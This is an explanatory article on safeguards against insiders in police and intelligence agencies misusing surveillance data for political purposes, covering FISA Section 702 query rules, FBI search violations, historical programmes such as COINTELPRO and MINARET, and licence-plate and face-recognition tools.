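# Safeguards against insiders misusing AI-powered surveillance for political ends

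## How insiders have used surveillance against political targets

Police forces and intelligence agencies keep large stores of data about people, such as intercepted messages, photographs of faces and records of where cars have been. Their staff search this data every day for ordinary reasons, such as tracing a stolen car or identifying a foreign spy. The same access lets them look up a protester, a campaign donor, a journalist or a member of Congress. Safeguards against this kind of misuse are the legal rules, software limits and reviews that restrict what authorised staff can search, make them account for each search, and expose and punish improper ones. They are needed because ordinary computer security is designed to keep strangers out, and these staff already have access.

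An *insider* is an employee, officer or contractor with authorised access to a surveillance system. A *query* is a search of data that an agency has already collected, by name, number, image or description. Collecting and querying fall under separate rules, and much of the trouble arises because a law can forbid an agency to target an American but still leave that American's messages in a database that staff can search.

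Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, added in 2008, allows the US government to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each one. When a targeted foreigner exchanges messages with someone in Ohio, the government collects both sides. Officials call this *incidental collection*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, rejects the word "incidental", and EFF's *Decoding 702* describes the capture of Americans' conversations as inherent and intentional. Binding rules called *minimization procedures* limit how much of this material an agency may keep and share, but they don't eliminate it. A search of the material that uses a term identifying an American or a US resident is called a *US person query*.

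Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, but collection continues because the law allows it until the current yearly certification expires, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The FISA Court, which meets mostly in secret and approves the programme's rules, approved the latest certification in March. Congress is still debating renewal and whether searches for Americans should require a warrant.

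An *audit log* records who searched for what, when and for what stated reason. The log is often the only evidence that a search took place, because searching changes nothing and the subject doesn't notice it.

### From a photograph or a description to a name

Searches used to begin with a name or a number, so the searcher had to know whom they were looking for. Three kinds of software have removed that requirement.

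Face recognition software reduces a photograph of a face to a list of numbers, then compares that list with those for a *gallery*, a set of stored faces with names attached, such as passport or visa pictures. It returns the closest match or a ranked set of candidates. It measures only similarity, so the closest match can be the wrong person. Agents of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) do this from a phone, with an app called Mobile Fortify. 404 Media's *Inside ICE's Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*, which draws on user manuals, describes an agent pointing the camera at someone and getting back, almost at once, a name, a date of birth, a nationality and any deportation decision by an immigration judge. According to the government's privacy analysis, as described in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify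 people*, the app sends the photograph to a border agency's matching service. If that finds nothing, the agent can capture fingerprints without contact and run them against a second database. The databases that feed the app hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion-Image Database* (2026), and agents have pulled images while detaining American protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants. Privacy International's *The 'Authoritarian Use of Technology'* (2026) covers face recognition at protests outside the United States, in Brazil, in Israel and the occupied Palestinian territories, and in the United Kingdom.

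Roadside cameras photograph every passing vehicle, and software reads the licence plate and stores it with the time, the place and features of the car. Police can look up a plate's registered owner, so they can trace where a known person's car has been, or list the cars that passed along a street at a given hour and identify their owners. Rankin and Lauer (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*, that thousands of agencies in 49 states can search and share data from the cameras of one company, Flock Safety. Stanley (2025), of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), objected that the company had also begun to analyse driving patterns and flag suspicious ones itself, before any officer had a suspect in mind.

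In plain-language search, a model trained to connect text with images compares what an officer types with stored footage and returns the pictures that fit best. The examples on Flock Safety's product page, *Flock FreeForm*, include "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat". Police have run at least hundreds of such searches for people instead of cars, some across many hundreds of cameras at once. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* found that some searches referred to the person's race or to signs of political affiliation. To get a name, police must then look up the plate of the car the person gets into or run a face search on the best frame. Bloomberg Law's *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* (2025) describes a tool Flock has since added that answers plain-language requests using police records and other data as well as images.

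An insider with a political motive can now start from a picture of a crowd and look up a demonstrator no officer has heard of as easily as one with a police file.

### Three routes to misuse

Misuse can happen in three ways. One person may search for their own reasons. Staff may run thousands of searches under a rule that they misread or that was too loose. The agency's leaders, or the politicians above them, may also want the search done. A control that works against one of these can be useless against another. Requiring a supervisor's approval stops a lone officer but does nothing when the supervisor ordered the search. The threat of dismissal deters someone who knows a search is wrong, but not an analyst who thinks it is right.

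### One person acting privately

The fullest list of deliberate misuse by individuals comes from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government. In a letter to Senator Charles Grassley, the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013) described 12 substantiated cases of intentional misuse since January 2003. Eight involved a current or former spouse or partner. One employee, posted abroad, found a foreign number in her husband's phone, suspected an affair and ordered collection on the number, which captured her husband's voice. A service member queried six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend on his first day with access. He said he had wanted to practise. Another man put nine phone numbers under collection and listened in on foreign women from about 1998 to 2003.

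A few cases did not involve romance. One service member searched a country's phone numbers to help him learn its language, and one analyst, while reading a legitimate target's messages, looked for the target's relative in the United States. No case on the list had a political target.

At least four of the 12 went beyond searching data the agency already held and ordered new collection. The software blocked one search, of an employee's own home number, because the number belonged to a US person. It returned the call records for his girlfriend's number because she was a foreigner.

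Five of the cases came to light through polygraph examinations or the employees' own admissions. Another surfaced because a woman told a colleague she suspected that the man she was sleeping with was listening to her calls. Audits of the search records caught four, and the employee's agency or an NSA compliance office found the remaining two by methods the letter doesn't describe. An audit found the searches for the former girlfriend within four days, but the man who looked up his girlfriend's number in 2004 didn't admit it until 2011, when he was due to take a polygraph. The total of twelve cases in more than ten years has to be a minimum, though it is small for an agency of that size. Nearly half the known offenders were found through a polygraph or a confession, so the count is missing people who said nothing and whose searches no audit caught.

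Police plate readers have led to similar cases. Rankin and Lauer reported in August 2026 that The Washington Post had counted nearly 50 cases of officers charged with or accused of using the cameras without authorisation, many of them to follow partners or relatives. That same week, the police department in Savannah, Georgia, dismissed six employees, four of them officers, for searching for friends and family and for letting an outside officer use the city's cameras. An optional audit function in Flock's software had exposed them. Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, told the reporters that anyone with policing experience could have foreseen such "curiosity searches", because older police databases had the same problem.

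There is little evidence that lone insiders go after political targets. The concern is mainly that the method they use against personal targets would work equally well against political ones. An officer who resents a city councillor needs the same login, and the same few seconds, as one checking on an ex-wife. The councillor is also less likely than the ex-wife to guess who was looking, so the misuse is less likely to be exposed by the victim's suspicion, as one case at the NSA was.

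### Staff applying a loose rule in bulk

The FBI receives only part of what the government collects under Section 702, covering about 3.67 per cent of all targets in 2024. Its staff may search that part if the query meets the *query standard*. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), the searcher must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and frame the search to avoid pulling in much else. Until 2024, a search for evidence of a crime could also qualify.

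From about 2016, Justice Department lawyers who review the FBI's queries found a rising number of violations. Some staff had misunderstood the standard for running a query. They applied one general reason, such as vetting a group of people for derogatory information, to everyone in the group without asking whether each name met the standard. Staff could also run many searches at once under a single justification, in what is called a *batch job*, so one wrong decision could produce thousands of improper queries. The main search tools also included Section 702 data by default, so users who did not opt out could search Americans' intercepted messages without knowing it. Witnesses told the inspector general that the FBI had chosen this default so that nobody would miss a warning of an attack. In 2018 the FISA Court ruled that the FBI's procedures, as staff were applying them, violated both the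 statute and the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches.

The best-known searches of this period came after the FBI had changed its systems and training. In June 2020, staff ran a batch search on people arrested during the unrest that followed the murder of George Floyd. There were 133 of them, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Tucker (2023) reported for the Associated Press, in *Court says FBI broke rules when scouring foreign intelligence*, that the FBI argued the searches were likely to return foreign intelligence, but that most of the FBI's reasons are blacked out in the published court opinion.

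Other searches concerned the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. One analyst ran 13 queries on suspects to see whether they had foreign ties. Another search used the name of someone believed to have been there, and the court could find no "analytical, investigative or evidentiary purpose" for it. According to the same opinion, quoted by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, one employee ran 23,132 separate US person queries to look for foreign influence, though there was no sign that any of the search terms were connected to it.

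In the best-known case, an analyst ran a batch search on more than 19,000 donors to the campaign of a congressional candidate who unsuccessfully challenged a sitting member. The analyst said that the campaign was a target of foreign influence, but Justice Department reviewers concluded that only eight of the identifiers had enough connection to foreign influence to justify a search.

FBI staff searched for members of Congress. Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, complained in March 2023 that the bureau had wrongly queried his name several times. The FBI's 2021 and 2022 reforms did not end such searches. The Record's *FBI improperly used warrantless search powers on US senator, others* (2023) describes searches in June 2022 for a US senator and a state senator, both reportedly targeted by a foreign intelligence service. It also describes a search that October using the Social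 Security number of a state judge who had complained to the FBI about a police chief's alleged civil rights violations. Reviewers found that all three searches failed to meet the required standard for such searches.

The official record attributes most of these searches to error. Senior FBI officials blamed confusion among the workforce. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General reports that the department's reviewers did too, and that they also blamed a default setting that made some users search the data without realizing it. The choice of targets fits that explanation, since an agency pursuing one party's enemies would be unlikely to search for both racial justice protesters and the Capitol crowd. However, the confusion may have extended beyond junior staff to the institution itself. In 2021 the FISA Court called the FBI's own reading of the standard "unreasonably lenient".

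Civil liberties groups do not accept that these were mistakes. Patrick Toomey of the ACLU spoke of "egregious abuses", and *Newly Released FISC Opinion Reveals FBI Misused FISA Section 702* (2023), from the privacy group EPIC, highlighted the court's phrase "broad, suspicionless queries". Their argument has some force, because the reviews could not establish motive. Reviewers checked whether the facts and wording of each query met the standard, so an analyst who disliked a candidate and typed "foreign influence" as the reason would look much like an analyst who believed it. The inspector general relied on the department lawyers' rulings and did not reassess individual queries. The evidence still shows carelessness, but least clearly in the donor search, where the bureau searched intercepted messages for 19,000 names because those people had given money to a candidate, and its stated reason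 covered few of them.

The government's own reviewers uncovered the searches. The Justice Department's National Security Division reviews samples of FBI queries, and a court rule requires it to report every violation it finds to the FISA Court. The court described these violations in an April 2022 opinion, which members of Congress received at the time. The public saw a heavily redacted version on 19 May 2023, almost three years after the protest searches. In its next yearly opinion, the court acknowledged that reviewers could check only a fraction of the queries, so serious violations might have gone unnoticed.

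### Leaders directing the search

Political purpose is easiest to prove when the request came from the top of government, but most of the evidence of such requests is half a century old. In 1975 the US Senate set up a committee under Frank Church, a Democrat, after press reports that intelligence agencies were spying on Americans at home. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) found that every administration from Franklin Roosevelt's to Richard Nixon's had permitted, and sometimes encouraged, agencies to handle essentially political intelligence. Presidents sought information about critics and rivals with hardly any pretence of a security purpose. Roosevelt asked the FBI to file the names of people who had sent telegrams opposing his defence policy. Harry Truman received reports on journalists' publishing plans. Lyndon Johnson asked for checks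 on the staff of Barry Goldwater, his opponent in the 1964 election.

Agency chiefs also acted on their own initiative, and sometimes hid their actions from the officials meant to supervise them. COINTELPRO, the FBI's counterintelligence programme, aimed to "disrupt" groups and "neutralize" people the bureau thought dangerous. Its agents sent anonymous letters to break up marriages, tried to get people sacked for their beliefs, and falsely labelled members of violent groups as informers, which exposed them to attack. The bureau also campaigned to destroy Martin Luther King Jr. as a civil rights leader from late 1963 until his death in 1968. It recorded him through microphones hidden in his hotel rooms and sent him a tape, with a note that he and his advisers read as a threat to release it unless he killed himself. The FBI used surveillance to gather material for this attack, so control over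 searches matters even to people who think being looked up is harmless.

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) ran Operation CHAOS from 1967 to 1973, during the protests against the Vietnam War. The agency indexed some 300,000 people in a computer system and opened files on about 7,200 Americans and more than 100 domestic groups.

The NSA's Project MINARET comes closest to a modern database search, because it matched names against communications the agency was already intercepting. The Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* traces its growth. In the autumn of 1967, under pressure from the White House, the Attorney General and the FBI, the Army set up a unit on civil disturbances. The unit's head, General William Yarborough, asked the NSA for anything that showed foreign governments influencing peace groups or Black Power organisations. A senior NSA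 official later called the request unprecedented. Other agencies then sent in names, and the NSA selected any intercepted message that contained one. Over six years the list included about 1,200 American names, some 950 of them from the FBI. By 1969 MINARET's written charter also covered Americans whose activities "may result in civil disturbances", even if they had no foreign link.

Between 1969 and 1973 the NSA sent out roughly 2,000 reports based on the American names. Most of the messages were personal and innocuous, and the committee found no significant foreign support or control of the protest movements. The stated reason for the effort was possible foreign influence, the same reason the FBI analyst gave half a century later for searching the 19,000 donors. That reason can be sincere and still apply to almost any political movement. One witness, who had coordinated a 1970 plan for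 more illegal domestic operations, warned the committee that officials would gradually move from "the kid with a bomb" to a protester carrying a picket sign, and then to someone whose bumper sticker backed the rival candidate.

Leaders do not always leave an order that an auditor could find. When asked whether the instructions had come from the president, Yarborough said there was plenty of evidence of deep presidential interest, but he knew of no direct order.

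The NSA also handled MINARET reports in a way that, in effect, removed the audit trail. Its staff classified them Top Secret, left off the agency's name and serial numbers, and kept them out of the regular files. The agency asked some recipients to destroy the reports or return them within two weeks, which it did not do even with its most sensitive legitimate intelligence. The committee concluded that the NSA took these precautions because American citizens appeared in the messages.

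People outside the chain of command exposed the FBI and NSA programs, partly by luck. In 1971 burglars took files from an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and mailed copies to newspapers, which made the name COINTELPRO public. According to Alpha History, press allegations about domestic spying pushed the Senate into its inquiry. The Justice Department discovered the NSA's MINARET project through a criminal case. In 1973 Henry Petersen, an assistant attorney general, asked the FBI and other agencies about any electronic surveillance relevant to a prosecution, and learned of a watch list previously unknown to the department. In one case where the NSA admitted to such surveillance, the government dropped the charges. In October, Petersen and Attorney General Elliot Richardson told the agency that the lists were of "questionable legality". The NSA, whose new director also had doubts, stopped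 using them that year. The public learned of the project only from Church's investigators.

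## Limiting what is kept and what a search reaches

An insider can find only data that the agency has kept and the search software covers. Limits on data therefore work whatever the searcher's motive. Once a message is deleted, an employee can't look it up, whether out of jealousy or under orders. An agency can collect less and delete sooner, or it can keep the same data and narrow what each search covers. With Section 702, Congress began by limiting what was collected and kept. The FBI narrowed its searches much later, after years of violations.

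### Minimization, from collection to the finished report

The basic US rule is the definition of minimization procedures in section 1801(h) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code (2009). It requires the Attorney General to adopt procedures "reasonably designed" to "minimize the acquisition and retention, and prohibit the dissemination" of private information about Americans who have not consented. These limits must be "consistent with the need of the United States" to gather, write up and share foreign intelligence. Section 702, elsewhere in the U.S. Code, uses the same definition for the messages it covers. The word "prohibit" applies only to sharing, so agencies must limit what they collect and store but may still hold a good deal of information about Americans.

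At the collection stage, the agency must explain in writing why each phone number or email address belongs to a foreigner abroad who is likely to have foreign intelligence. This limits whom the government targets, but it does not remove Americans' side of their conversations with targets. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US spy agencies, reported 349,823 targets in 2025, a fifth more than the year before, in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026).

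The FBI may receive messages only for targets relevant to a full national security investigation that it already has open. In 2025 that was about 3 per cent of targets, or roughly 10,600, about the same number as in 2024 even though the total grew. A new category of collection on drug trafficking, which the FISA Court approved in April 2025, goes only to the NSA and the CIA. The court had rejected the first version in February because those agencies' procedures did not spell out a stricter test for information about Americans, which must be necessary to a foreign intelligence purpose and not merely related to it.

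Officials call a message "unminimized", or raw, until someone has decided whether it contains foreign intelligence or whether the agency may keep it for another reason. Under their procedures, agencies have generally been able to keep raw messages for five years after the yearly certification that authorized collecting them expires.

The last stage is dissemination, when the NSA writes up its findings and sends them to other parts of government. The NSA usually *masks* Americans in these reports, replacing a name with a phrase such as "a named U.S. person". It may give the name if the person consented, if the information was already public, if the reader needs the name to understand the intelligence, or if the message contains evidence of a crime and is going to law enforcement.

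A reader who wants a masked name has to request it, a process officials call *unmasking*. The reader must show a need to know, and the release must satisfy the minimization procedures. A designated NSA official decides, and only the person who asked receives the name. Between a presidential election and the inauguration, requests to identify members of the incoming president's transition team need extra documentation and approval.

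US intelligence agencies rarely refuse unmasking requests. They received 14,174 in 2025, with one agency's figures still missing, and approved 13,380 (94 per cent) and refused 239 outright. The high approval rate could reflect careful requesters or lenient officials. The NSA also openly names Americans in more of its original reports. The number of its Section 702 reports that mention Americans hardly changed between 2023 and 2025, at about 4,000 a year, but the number that openly named at least one rose from 1,243 to 2,000. "Americans" here includes companies, so some of the names are those of firms. The number of identities unmasked nearly doubled in 2025, to 24,487, which ODNI attributes to a single report on foreign attempts to hack critical infrastructure.

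Masking would have hindered Project MINARET, in which the NSA distributed intercepted messages because they contained Americans' names. An official with a political motive now has to request a masked name, which leaves a record. But masking hides names only in finished reports, so an analyst searching the raw messages still sees every name.

### Why searches needed a rule of their own

Minimization rules mostly apply after someone has opened a message and must decide whether to keep or share it, but a search comes before that. The FBI loaded its raw Section 702 messages into its own databases, where trained staff could search them by name, number or email address. An analyst could obey every rule on masking and sharing and still read what a campaign donor had written to a foreign target.

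The FBI's test for searches was originally part of its minimization procedures. In 2018 Congress required separate *querying procedures*, which the Attorney General adopts and the FISA Court reviews every year for consistency with the Fourth Amendment. Agencies must also record each US person search term they use.

The court ruled against the FBI in 2018 when it reviewed the first set. It reasoned that the bureau had run so many unjustified searches for Americans that the searches undid the protection minimization was supposed to give.

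### Changing the default

Accidental searches of Section 702 data continued under the old default, which included the data unless the user opted out. In June 2021, on instructions from the Justice Department's leadership, the FBI changed the Data Integration and Visualization System (DIVS), a tool that searched many databases at once, to leave out the intercepted messages unless the user opted in. It made the same change to its main Section 702 system in August. The FBI also added a reminder for users who might have forgotten to opt in.

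The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General gives the new default setting more credit than any other system change. It says the setting had a "major impact" because it ended most of the searches that staff had unintentionally run against Section 702 data. In April 2022 the FISA Court compared the three months after the change with three months earlier in 2021. It found a "precipitous decline" in searches for Americans and could see no explanation except the new default. Broukhim and Jovanovic (2023) report in *FISA Court's Section 702 Opinion and Memo, Explained* that the same opinion disclosed more than 278,000 improper searches of raw FISA data.

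The yearly counts from ODNI's reports show the same fall. Each covers the twelve months to the end of November.

| Year ending November | FBI searches using US person terms |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The 2021 peak exaggerates the effect of the new default. CyberScoop reported that about 1.9 million searches in the first half of that year came from one investigation into foreign attempts to hack US infrastructure. The table leaves out duplicates, and those searches may include some. Even if they include none, more than a million other searches remain, so the drop to 119,383 is still about ninefold. Another change also contributed to the fall: in June 2021 the FBI began to require a lawyer's approval for batch jobs of 100 searches or more. The inspector general mentions both changes when describing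 the fall, but did not try to measure the effect of any single reform because so many came within a few years.

The figures count search terms, not people, so one person with a name, a passport number and three email addresses can account for five search terms. Batch searches also inflate the figures, because if one name in a batch of fifty belongs to an American, the FBI counts all fifty. The 2024 figure, however, omits searches made with a filtering tool whose use the main system did not record, which lowers the count.

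The count fell by a further 90 per cent in 2024, when the new law, RISAA, required approval before every search for an American, then rose by a third in 2025. Of the 2025 searches, 3,934 concerned a target or subject of an FBI investigation, and 786 were mainly meant to protect the person searched for, such as the victim of a hack. The Record reported that only 38 per cent of searches returned any Section 702 data in 2024, and 28 per cent in 2025.

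RISAA also made the opt-in setting a legal requirement, though the FBI may instead use other controls that can reasonably be expected to prevent accidental searches. The setting does little to prevent deliberate searches, since an employee who wants to look up a politician can select the option. But someone who has chosen to include intercepted messages can hardly claim later not to have known that the search would cover them.

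### How long to keep the data

Deletion is the only one of these limits that a determined insider cannot get around. It matters most for data collected about everyone, whether or not they are suspected of anything, such as licence-plate records from cameras. US states have set very different retention periods for these records. New Hampshire requires police to purge a plate record within three minutes unless it led to an arrest or a citation, or matched a car that police are looking for. Maine allows 21 days, and Virginia chose the same period in 2025. Georgia's 2018 law allows 30 months.

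These retention periods determine which political questions an insider can answer. Suppose an official wants to know, a month after a demonstration, whose cars were near it. In New Hampshire, the records would be gone, although the cameras can still alert police to a stolen car as it passes. In Maine, the records would have been deleted about a week earlier. In Georgia, the official could search back through an entire election campaign.

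A legislature that picks a short retention period, such as 21 days, accepts that some cases will go unsolved. Detectives often learn of a suspect weeks after a crime, when the record that would have placed the car at the scene has already been deleted. This is the usual argument for keeping plate records for months or years. It applies to ordinary drivers' records as much as to criminals', since no one can tell in advance which will matter.

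A time limit also doesn't cover copies that have already left the system. An officer can export a search result on the first day and keep it in a case file, and another agency with a copy may keep it longer. A limit of a few weeks doesn't stop someone from searching the morning after a protest either, so the reach of a search matters as well as the age of the data. California's 2015 law, for example, lets police share license plate data only with other public agencies, and in 2023 the state's attorney general told police that this excludes federal and out-of-state agencies.

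### Separate databases and separate purposes

The FBI went further in September 2023 and removed Section 702 and other FISA material from DIVS. An agent running a name through the bureau's other records can no longer bring in intercepted messages by ticking a box. Almost all searches of those messages now take place in the main Section 702 system, a separate system that holds material collected under FISA. Employees described it to the inspector general as "antiquated" and "brittle". The FBI plans to replace it but has set no date. The opt-in rule will apply to the new system too, but a default gives less protection than a separate database, and the designers will have to decide again how easily staff can search intercepted messages alongside other records.

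Separating databases is one way to enforce *purpose limitation*, the principle that an agency should use data only for the purpose it was collected for, or for one the law treats as compatible. RISAA applied a version of this principle to the FBI. Staff may no longer search Section 702 data solely for evidence of a crime, except to address a threat to life or serious injury, or to meet a legal duty to preserve or disclose material in court proceedings. The system blocks any search for which the user selects crime as the only purpose. Even when a lawyer approves an exception, technical staff run the search and pass on the results. In the year to November 2025 the FBI ran 1,081 such searches about Americans, all for court disclosure.

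The block has a weakness because it relies on what the user declares. An earlier rule required the FBI to report searches for Americans made solely to find evidence of a crime. In 2021 the FISA Court said that a report of no such searches over three months "strains credulity".

On 16 February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on laws in the states of Hesse and Hamburg that governed merged police data. Police in Hesse used hessenDATA, a platform built on software from the American company Palantir, to search and link databases that officers had previously consulted one by one. These databases covered witnesses, victims and people who had merely reported something to the police, as well as suspects. Hamburg had passed a similar law but had not yet used it.

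The judges started from purpose limitation, the rule in their earlier decisions that police may use data for a new purpose only if the law would let them collect the same data again for that purpose by equally intrusive means. They held that meeting this rule is not enough for automated analysis, which intrudes on privacy in its own right. Linking records can reveal things about a person that no single record contains, and can come close to producing a full profile.

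In the court's view, the seriousness of the intrusion depends on what data goes in and what the software may do with it. Where a law sets few limits on either, police may run the analysis only if facts point to a specific danger to something as important as life or liberty. To let police act on weaker grounds, a legislature must restrict the data or the methods. Both state laws allowed almost unlimited analysis to prevent future crimes without requiring such a danger, so both violated the constitutional right to control one's personal data. The court struck down Hamburg's provision at once but left Hesse's in force under tighter conditions until the end of September 2023 at the latest, so the state could rewrite it.

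The court allowed merged databases but made the justification for using them depend on how much they combine, which differs from the American approach. Under the FBI's query standard, each of the 19,000 campaign donors' names had to be likely to bring up foreign intelligence. Under the German reasoning, the first question would be whether anyone may run such an analysis on people suspected of nothing when there is no specific danger. The comparison is loose, since the judgment concerned police, not intelligence services. The German rule also shares a weakness with the American one, because an officer who invents a danger gets the same results as one who has found a real one.

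### Whether separation hides threats

Agencies object that dividing data hides connections, which was the worry behind the FBI's old default. If agents must opt in, they will miss links they do not suspect. ODNI adds that searches can protect people, since a search that returns nothing may show that an innocent traveller is not the terrorist with the same name and spare that person further investigation.

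Several FBI and Justice Department witnesses told the inspector general they were very worried about the fall in searches and what the bureau might miss as a result. Their evidence was mostly second-hand. None of the witnesses who ran searches said they were reluctant to do so, though they had heard of colleagues who were. Nobody has studied why the number of searches fell.

The objection is weak when applied to the change of default. Anyone with a reason to look can still search the data, and most of the searches that disappeared were ones nobody had intended to run. The query standard also requires specific facts before a search, which rules out lucky discoveries in an American's messages by agents who had no reason to expect them. Anyone who wants such discoveries is arguing against the standard and should make the case for changing it.

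The drop in 2024 is harder to dismiss because accidental searches had mostly stopped by then. Many of the searches that disappeared that year may have been ones staff once thought worth running. Some were probably unjustified and others useful, but the totals do not show how many of each.

European police forces take a middle course between merging data and walling it off when they compare DNA profiles across borders. The system reports only whether another country's database holds a match, and the officer must make a separate request to learn whose it is. An agent could likewise learn that intercepted messages mention a person without being able to read the messages. That would address much of the worry about hidden links. But even a match alone reveals that a person appears in intelligence files, which may be all a hostile searcher needs if that person is a journalist or a candidate.

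## Requiring a reason before each search

Limits on data don't stop someone from searching what an agency has lawfully kept. Between 1,500 and 2,500 FBI employees searched messages collected under Section 702 in the year to April 2025, and each of them could type in any name. A further control is to require searchers to write down why they want the information before they get it.

Having to write down a reason slows the searcher down, and someone who tries to state the facts behind a search may find there aren't any. It also gives reviewers something to test. They often ask about a search weeks or months later, when the person who ran it may have forgotten why. The FBI doesn't require written reasons for searches about foreigners, and the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General notes that staff may have to go through old records to explain those searches. One mid-sized field office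 has required a reason for every search since June 2023, and witnesses there said its agents and analysts appreciated having a record made at the time.

Neither benefit amounts to much unless the reason has to meet a test. "Curiosity" is a reason, after all.

### The query standard

Under the FBI's test, a search must have a foreign intelligence purpose, specific facts that make it likely to succeed, and a narrow design.

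Suppose an agent is investigating a foreign intelligence officer whose messages the FBI already receives under Section 702. An informant reports that the officer has been emailing an engineer at an American shipyard since March, and supplies the engineer's address. To find out what the officer's service wants from the shipyard, the agent searches for that address within that one case, from March onwards. The informant's report is a specific fact that links the address to the officer, and the limits on case and date keep out most of the engineer's unrelated messages, so the search meets the standard. It would do so even if the engineer had done nothing wrong, because the standard concerns what the search is likely to find.

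Suppose that 300 residents of a coastal town sign a petition against a naval base, and that a hostile government has also denounced the base. An analyst wonders whether that government is behind the petition and searches for all 300 names. The purpose is acceptable, since covert foreign influence is a proper subject for intelligence. But the analyst knows only that these people signed, so the search fails for lack of facts. It also fails on design, because searching for common names with no limit on case or date will bring up messages about strangers who share them. If the analyst learned that one signatory was taking money from the hostile government's embassy, a search for that person might pass, but searches for the other 299 would still fail.

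The analyst in this example could be sincere. Purpose depends largely on what the searcher is thinking, so most of the protection comes from requiring specific facts, which a reviewer can check, for example, by asking to see the informant's report.

Justice Department lawyers apply the standard strictly. They examined about 9,089 searches for Americans in the year to April 2025 and found that 68 failed it. In 37 of those, the user had mistyped the search term, which counts as a failure because the user has no facts to justify searching for the mistyped term. Another 13 failed on design, nearly all because the user forgot to apply limits that a lawyer had approved. The remaining 18 lacked sufficient facts, mostly because the FBI couldn't connect the search term to the person under investigation, or that person to a foreign power. In a separate review of searches about foreigners, one user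 failed the purpose test 43 times by searching for junk mail to mark it as uninteresting. The FISA Court has since approved an exception for such searches.

### How the FBI rebuilt its reason field

Before 2019, FBI staff didn't have to write down a reason for their searches. The CIA, the NSA and the National Counterterrorism Center, which also receive raw Section 702 messages, already required a written explanation for searches about Americans. In October 2018 the FISA Court ruled against the FBI's procedures, noting that the missing explanations made the bureau's searches harder to review. Outside lawyers the court had appointed as advisers proposed that staff write a justification before looking at any results. The court favoured the idea because it would help reviewers and make staff think about the standard as they searched.

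The government rewrote the procedures, and the court approved them in September 2019. Users had to label each search term as identifying an American, presumably identifying one, or neither. If they chose either of the first two labels, the software hid the Section 702 messages on the results page until they gave a justification. They could type one or pick from a drop-down list of common situations, such as the person being the subject of an open investigation or having been in contact with a surveillance target.

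The list was the weak point, because a choice from it shows a reviewer what kind of case the searcher had in mind but none of the facts. The FBI's procedures required a written statement of facts, and in September 2021 the court said it was "questionable how effectively" the list produced one. By then reviewers had found the batch search on people arrested during the 2020 protests, which FBI staff ran after the bureau introduced the list.

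That autumn the FBI made users explain in their own words why each search for an American met the standard. Users still entered the reason after running the search but before opening the results. Reviewers then found several cases in which staff had run a search and used a workaround to read the messages without entering a reason. In September 2023 the FBI closed that gap by changing the software so that it would not run the search until the user had entered a reason. This also prevents users from writing a reason to fit what the search turned up.

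RISAA made the written statement a legal requirement in April 2024. The FBI must also record the search term, the date and the person who ran the search.

The box appears only when the user marks a term as American, so it still depends on an honest and accurate label. Before the 2023 change, one employee labelled an American's identifier as foreign to see the results without writing anything. Most wrong labels have been mistakes. Reviewers found more than 60,000 mislabelled searches in 2021, and over 90 per cent of those treated an American as a foreigner. In the year after RISAA they found 66 such errors, or 0.6 per cent of the searches they checked that carried a foreign label. A single user relying on outdated guidance made 37 of them.

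A reason field also covers only actions the software counts as searches. The FBI's main Section 702 system had a filter that let staff select one participant in a target's communications and read only that person's messages. It never prompted them for a reason. Justice Department lawyers learned of the filter in August 2024 and later concluded that using it counted as a query. The FBI switched it off in early 2025 and rebuilt it with the usual prompts.

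### Why the error rate fell

Justice Department reviewers judged that about 9.4 per cent of the searches they examined in 2021 failed the query standard. The share fell to 3.1 per cent in 2022 and to under 1 per cent in the year to April 2025. The FBI's own auditors found that compliance rose from 82 per cent of sampled searches between April 2020 and March 2021 to 96 per cent between July 2021 and March 2022, though both samples included searches of other FISA material.

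The inspector general thinks the written reason probably contributed to this, and reports that the department's lawyers agree. But the reforms overlapped, and the inspector general did not measure their separate effects. The new default setting and the approval rule for large batch jobs came only months before free-text reasons were required. Detailed guidance followed in November 2021 and compulsory training in 2022. By the last period in the series, a lawyer was also approving almost every search for an American.

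The change of default would have lowered the error rate by itself, by reducing accidental searches of intercepted messages, which can't have had a good reason. Reviewers also went from checking samples to checking every search that carried an American label after RISAA. They rely partly on staff's written explanations, so some of the fall in errors may reflect better explanations rather than better searches. The requirement probably had some effect, but the figures can't show how large it was.

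### A reason field with no standard behind it

Flock Safety's licence-plate software has also long had a box for the reason. Police typed a few words, or just one, and the search ran. Flock's contracts limit searches to "bona fide investigations" of crime, but no federal law governs licence-plate readers. According to *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool for stalking* (2026), a Washington Post investigation carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, many of the roughly 18,000 US police agencies set their own rules.

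EFF used public records requests to obtain logs of more than 12 million Flock searches that over 3,900 agencies ran between December 2024 and October 2025. More than 50 of the agencies ran hundreds of searches connected with protests, often giving only "protest" as the reason. Police in Lubbock, Texas, entered "protest veh" as the reason for searching 5,966 camera networks for a Tennessee plate on the day of a rally about immigration policy and mental health. Police in Tempe, Arizona, ran a search after a demonstration against the Trump administration, apparently for any red vehicle on the road during a certain period. Three agencies ran dozens of searches aimed at Direct Action Everywhere, an animal-rights group that uses civil disobedience.

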